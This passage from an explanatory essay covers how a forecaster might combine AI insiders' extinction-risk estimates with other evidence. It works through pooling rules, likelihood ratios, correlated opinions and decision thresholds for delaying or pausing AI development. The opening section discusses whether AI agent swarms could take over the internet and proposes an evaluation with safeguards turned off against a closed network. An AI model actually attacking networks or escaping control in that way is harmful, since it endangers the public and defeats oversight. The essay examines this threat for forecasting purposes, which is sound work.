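Security specialists disagreed about how plausible this was. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026), Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify called a takeover of the whole internet nearly impossible because it runs on so many networks and technologies. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, pointed out that an ordinary botnet costs its owner little to run, whereas AI agents need models and computing power. A company can cut off access to its own models, and attackers who use open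 ones still have to pay for computing power. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel, another security company, thought swarms of agents could already do billions of dollars of damage by breaking into a few widely used software providers, though that would fall short of taking over the internet.

Amodei could still be right even if AI agents haven't taken over the internet by September 2027. He said that agents could be capable of a takeover, and they might have that ability without anyone setting them loose. If companies slow down and improve their safeguards, as he asked them to, nobody will be able to score his forecast, just as nobody can score Christiano's coin flip.

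If companies don't slow down, a fair test would be to turn off the safeguards on the best models available by that date, including unreleased ones, and have them attack a large closed network. The evaluators would have to define a takeover beforehand, for example as controlling half the machines for a week while defenders try to remove the models. If the models fell well short, the prediction would be a miss even if they succeeded a year later, though that delay would be within the range Todd found for other company leaders' forecasts.

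## How a forecaster can combine an insider's number with other evidence

Suppose an outside forecaster puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 2% and an insider says 25%. Assume that both mean the same event over the same period, although real statements rarely match this neatly (Amodei's 25% was for a broader event). The forecaster thinks the insider knows something useful and wants to combine the two numbers into a new estimate. The obvious approach is to average them, but there are two common ways to do that, and one gives about twice the answer of the other here.

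### Averaging the two numbers

If the forecaster gives the insider 30% of the weight, averaging the probabilities gives

0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 25% = 8.9%

The alternative is to average log-odds, which are the logarithms of the odds. The odds are 1 to 49 for the forecaster and 1 to 3 for the insider. Averaging their logarithms is the same as raising each to the power of its weight and multiplying:

(1/49)^0.7 × (1/3)^0.3 ≈ 0.047, or a probability of about 4.5%

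The larger number dominates a plain average. The insider's estimate contributes 7.5 of the 8.9 percentage points, so a forecaster who started at 0.02% instead of 2% would still end up at 7.5%. Averaging log-odds would give that forecaster about 0.2%, because the drop from 2% to 0.02% is as large on that scale as the rise from 2% to 67%.

The right average depends on where the numbers come from. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that averaging probabilities is exactly right when one of two cases applies and nobody knows which. In the paper's example, "Cambridge" in a question could mean the English city or the one in Massachusetts. If a claim has a 30% chance of being true of one and an 80% chance of being true of the other, and both meanings are equally likely, its overall chance is 55%. A forecaster who sees a 30% chance that the insider's whole picture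 of AI is correct, and otherwise trusts their own, is in the same position and should give the weighted average, 8.9%.

Averaging log-odds is right in other situations, for instance when both people have separate evidence and exaggerate its strength by the same particular amount. If they have separate evidence and don't exaggerate, neither average is right. The forecaster should then multiply the two odds and divide by the odds from which both people started. If both started at 1%, the result is

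(1/49) × (1/3) × 99 ≈ 0.67, or a probability of about 40%

The combined probability is higher than either person's number because each found a different reason to worry. If both had started at 5%, the forecaster's evidence would have been reassuring, and the combined probability would be about 11%. The formula works only if both people are well calibrated, which nobody can check for predictions of extinction.

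Tammet and colleagues simulated bets to see how much money the wrong rule would cost. In cases like the "Cambridge" one, averaging probabilities would turn $1 into about $64 over 100 rounds and averaging log-odds would turn it into about $56, while multiplying the odds would leave about 18 cents. When the evidence was separate, multiplying did best and the two averages were again close. The two averages differ much more when one of the probabilities being combined is very small.

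Tests on real questions haven't shown that one way of combining forecasts is clearly best. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) combined forecasts from 1,121 pairs of language models and checked how often a pair matched or beat a stronger model. When they learned the weights from a random half or so of the questions and tested them on the rest, averaging probabilities succeeded for 28% of pairs and averaging log-odds for 7%. With equal weights, the rates were 6% and 5%. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) notes that plain averaging is the most common method in fields such as meteorology and medicine, and that it often beats more complex methods.

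Plain averages of small probabilities are also suspect because random mistakes raise them. Someone estimating a true risk of 2% can be at most two points too low but up to 98 points too high. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, which Mellers and Tetlock co-wrote, describes this drift towards 50% and says it arguably doesn't affect averaged log-odds. But if the uncertainty is about which expert to trust, the case for a plain average is stronger. *Average probabilities, not log odds* recommends a plain average for two experts who say 1% and 10%, which gives 5.5%, compared with 3.2% for averaged log-odds.

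Tournament forecasters often then push the average away from 50%, as the winning method in the Good Judgment Project did. Multiplying the log-odds by 1.5 would turn the 4.5% average into about 1%. This adjustment makes sense when 50% is a reasonable starting point before seeing the evidence, which hardly anyone thinks is true of extinction.

The weight matters as much as the type of average. Giving the insider's number a weight of 10% instead of 30% lowers the plain average to 4.3%, and a weight of 50% raises it to 13.5%. Peng and colleagues learned their weights from hundreds of questions with known answers, and most of the advantage of plain averaging came from learning the weights. A forecaster has no past extinctions to learn from, so the 30% weight is a guess.

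### Treating the statement as evidence

A weight also leaves out the reasons for trusting or doubting the insider. Morris's *Decision Analysis Expert Use* (1974) developed a way to include them, using Bayesian inference to combine an expert's opinion with the listener's own. The listener updates with a likelihood ratio, which compares how likely the expert would be to give that opinion if the event were going to happen with how likely if it were not. The MIT OpenCourseWare course notes *Use of Experts & Bayes' Theorem* treat the probabilities behind that ratio as the "observer's judgment", so the listener has to estimate them.

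Suppose the forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that the world is dangerous, with a 30% risk of extinction, and a 90% chance that it is fairly safe, with a 1% risk. The starting estimate is

0.10 × 30% + 0.90 × 1% = 3.9%

The insider then says 25%. If insiders would speak this way 1.5 times as readily in the dangerous world as in the safe one, the odds of being in the dangerous world rise from 1 to 9 to 1.5 to 9, a probability of 14.3%. If they would do so five times as readily, the probability is 35.7%. The new estimates are

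ratio of 1.5: 0.143 × 30% + 0.857 × 1% ≈ 5.1%

ratio of 5: 0.357 × 30% + 0.643 × 1% ≈ 11.4%

The ratio here compares two kinds of world, while earlier examples compared a future with a catastrophe and one without. This is more realistic because insiders can't see the future and, at best, see signs of how dangerous the present situation is.

Suppose an insider with no other reason to speak would give such a high number with a probability of 50% in the dangerous world and 10% in the safe one. That is a ratio of five. Now add a 40% chance that the insider would have given it regardless:

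in the dangerous world: 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.50 = 70%

in the safe world: 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 46%

The ratio drops to about 1.5. That 40% could come from habit, from beliefs the person held before joining the company, or from a commercial motive, although critics have little evidence of one. Amodei, for instance, would probably have repeated his 10–25% in June 2026 in either world.

News coverage shrinks the ratio further, because journalists report whoever sounds the alarm. If each of 20 senior researchers has a 20% chance of posting a warning in the dangerous world and a 5% chance in the safe one, a warning from one researcher chosen in advance has a ratio of four. But the chance that at least one of them posts a warning is 99% in the dangerous world and 64% in the safe one, so learning only that somebody did has a ratio of about 1.5. A forecaster can recover some of the lost information by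 finding out how many of the 20 stayed silent.

An insider's silence is also evidence. In the first example, where the insider would speak up with a probability of 50% or 10%, hearing nothing should lower the estimate from 3.9% to about 2.7%. A forecaster who raises their estimate after every warning but never lowers it when insiders who could have spoken stay silent will end up too alarmed.

A change of view can be stronger evidence than a repeated number, since habit and old beliefs don't explain it. Suppose an insider had a 30% chance of sharply raising their estimate in a world where AI is dangerous and a 5% chance in one where it is safe. Seeing them raise it would then have a likelihood ratio of six and move a forecaster from 3.9% to 19.6%. Christiano's change of view this autumn should move a forecaster less if they had already reacted to the mostly public mathematical results behind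 it.

Giving up something valuable is mainly evidence that a person is sincere. Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic, which someone who only wanted attention would be less likely to do. But someone who was already frightened when they joined might also resign, whether the risk was high or low, and Coxon had been there for only about two months. Such a sacrifice is better evidence of the risk itself when the person had long been calm and makes it soon after seeing new internal results.

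The method gives precise answers, but all its inputs are guesses. A forecaster who began with a 1% chance of the dangerous world instead of 10% would estimate only a 2.4% risk of catastrophe after a statement with a ratio of five. The choice of hypotheses also limits the estimate, because a forecaster who puts the risk in the dangerous world at 30% can't go above that after any statement, even if the insider says 90%.

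### Correcting for overlap

Updating separately for each of the several insiders who spoke up in September 2026 would treat their errors as independent. If ten of them made statements with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each, the combined ratio would be 1.5^10, or about 58, and the estimate would rise from 3.9% to about 26%.

People who read the same essays and work at the same few companies tend to make the same mistakes. The statistician Leslie Kish worked out a correction for survey samples. If n equally reliable opinions have errors with an average correlation of r, they are worth

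n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. Ten opinions with a correlation of 0.6 count as 10/6.4, or about 1.6. Used as a rough exponent, that makes the combined ratio about 1.9 and the estimate 6.0%. Recruiting more people of the same kind hardly helps, because the total can never exceed 1/r, which is about 1.7 here.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, reached the same general conclusion for numerical estimates. Clemen (1987), in *Combining Overlapping Information*, studied experts who share information. People can also come to share information by listening to one another, as those who replied to Coxon's thread may have done. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation* (2026) cites research showing that social influence makes people's estimates converge without making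 them more accurate.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much the errors of nine language models from seven developers overlapped. The models judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, mainly on whether the second followed from the first, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine together were about as informative as 2.2 independent models. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, but if their errors had been independent, fewer than one such pair would have been expected. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. The best single model did about as well as the whole panel, and clearly better on a second set of sentences.

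Kohli could calculate the correlation because the questions had known answers. Nobody knows the errors in forecasts of extinction, so a forecaster has to guess the correlation. The result isn't very sensitive to the guess, since ten opinions count as 2.7 with a correlation of 0.3 and as 1.2 with a correlation of 0.8. The formula assumes that the opinions are equally reliable, so a forecaster can't use it to decide whether one person with unusually good access should outweigh the other nine.

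Julian Kauk's November 2026 study of 241 language models, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, is an extreme case of combining forecasts that may share errors. If the models were independent, their average of 10.2% would have a margin of error of only about 0.6 points, because their answers varied little. If their errors had a correlation of 0.9, which is only a guess, all 241 models would count as about 1.1 independent opinions.

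Even that one opinion may be secondhand, since 18% of the models' explanations mention surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. A forecaster who has already used those surveys should give the models' agreement almost no further weight. Estimates from models released since March 2026 were even closer together than those from older models, perhaps because the newer ones share more training data. The typical model's estimate rose from 7.0% among the cheapest models to 13.2% among the most expensive, which tend to be more capable. That rise is harder to explain as repetition of other people's views, though Kauk warns that price is an imperfect guide to capability.

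### Questions to ask of a stated probability

- What event does the number refer to, by what date, and on what conditions?
- How likely would this person be to say the same thing if the danger were small?
- Did they hold this view before they had inside access, and what has changed it since?
- Which of their reasons has the forecaster already taken into account?
- Who else has spoken, who has stayed silent, and did they influence one another?
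- What did the person give up by saying it?

Hubinger's post clearly answers only the first question. The second affects the size of the update most, and the forecaster will usually have to guess the answer.

### Whether the discount changes a decision

Some decisions come out the same whatever discount the forecaster chooses. Tammet and colleagues use a standard rule for precautions that prevent a loss completely, which is to act when the probability of the loss is greater than the cost of the precaution divided by the size of the loss. If checking an answer costs a fifth as much as releasing a faulty one, it is worth checking whenever the chance of a fault is above 20%. Most precautions against extinction would remove only part of the risk, so the rule becomes

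act if p > cost / (share of the risk removed × loss)

Suppose a government is deciding whether to delay a powerful new model by a month so that outsiders can test it. If advanced AI would soon save 20 million lives a year through better medicine, the delay would lead to about 1.7 million deaths. If the tests would remove a twentieth of the risk that AI kills all 8.2 billion people now alive, the delay is worthwhile when that risk is above about 0.4%. The tests would save an expected 8 million lives if the risk is 2% and 41 million if it is 10%, so the government should order the delay in either case.

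A five-year pause in development is a harder choice. On the same assumptions, it would cost 100 million lives. If it removed a fifth of the risk, the threshold would be

100 million / (0.2 × 8.2 billion) ≈ 6.1%

At a 2% probability of catastrophe, the pause would save an expected 33 million lives, fewer than would be lost because of it. At 10%, it would save an expected 164 million. The table applies both thresholds to the estimates above.

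| Method | Estimate | One-month delay | Five-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging log-odds | 4.5% | Yes | No |
| One statement, ratio of 1.5 | 5.1% | Yes | No |
| Ten overlapping statements, ratio of 1.5 each | 6.0% | Yes | No, narrowly |
| Averaging probabilities | 8.9% | Yes | Yes |
| One statement, ratio of 5 | 11.4% | Yes | Yes |
| Ten statements treated as independent | 26% | Yes | Yes |

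Other assumptions can matter as much as the discount. If the pause removed half the risk, the threshold would fall to 2.4%, and every estimate in the table would be high enough to justify the pause. Counting another 10 billion people who would otherwise be born this century would have nearly the same effect. But if the pause let a less careful country take the lead, it might not reduce the risk at all, and then no probability of catastrophe would justify it.

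Morris also considered how much an expert's advice is worth to a decision maker, and the same approach can put a value on better evidence. The forecaster at 5.1% would reject the pause but still see a 14.3% chance that the world is the dangerous kind. If it is, a pause would save 492 million lives and lose 100 million. Finding out for certain before deciding would save an expected 0.143 × 392 million, or about 56 million lives. On these made-up numbers, a month of testing with even a 3% chance of settling the question would be worth the delay.
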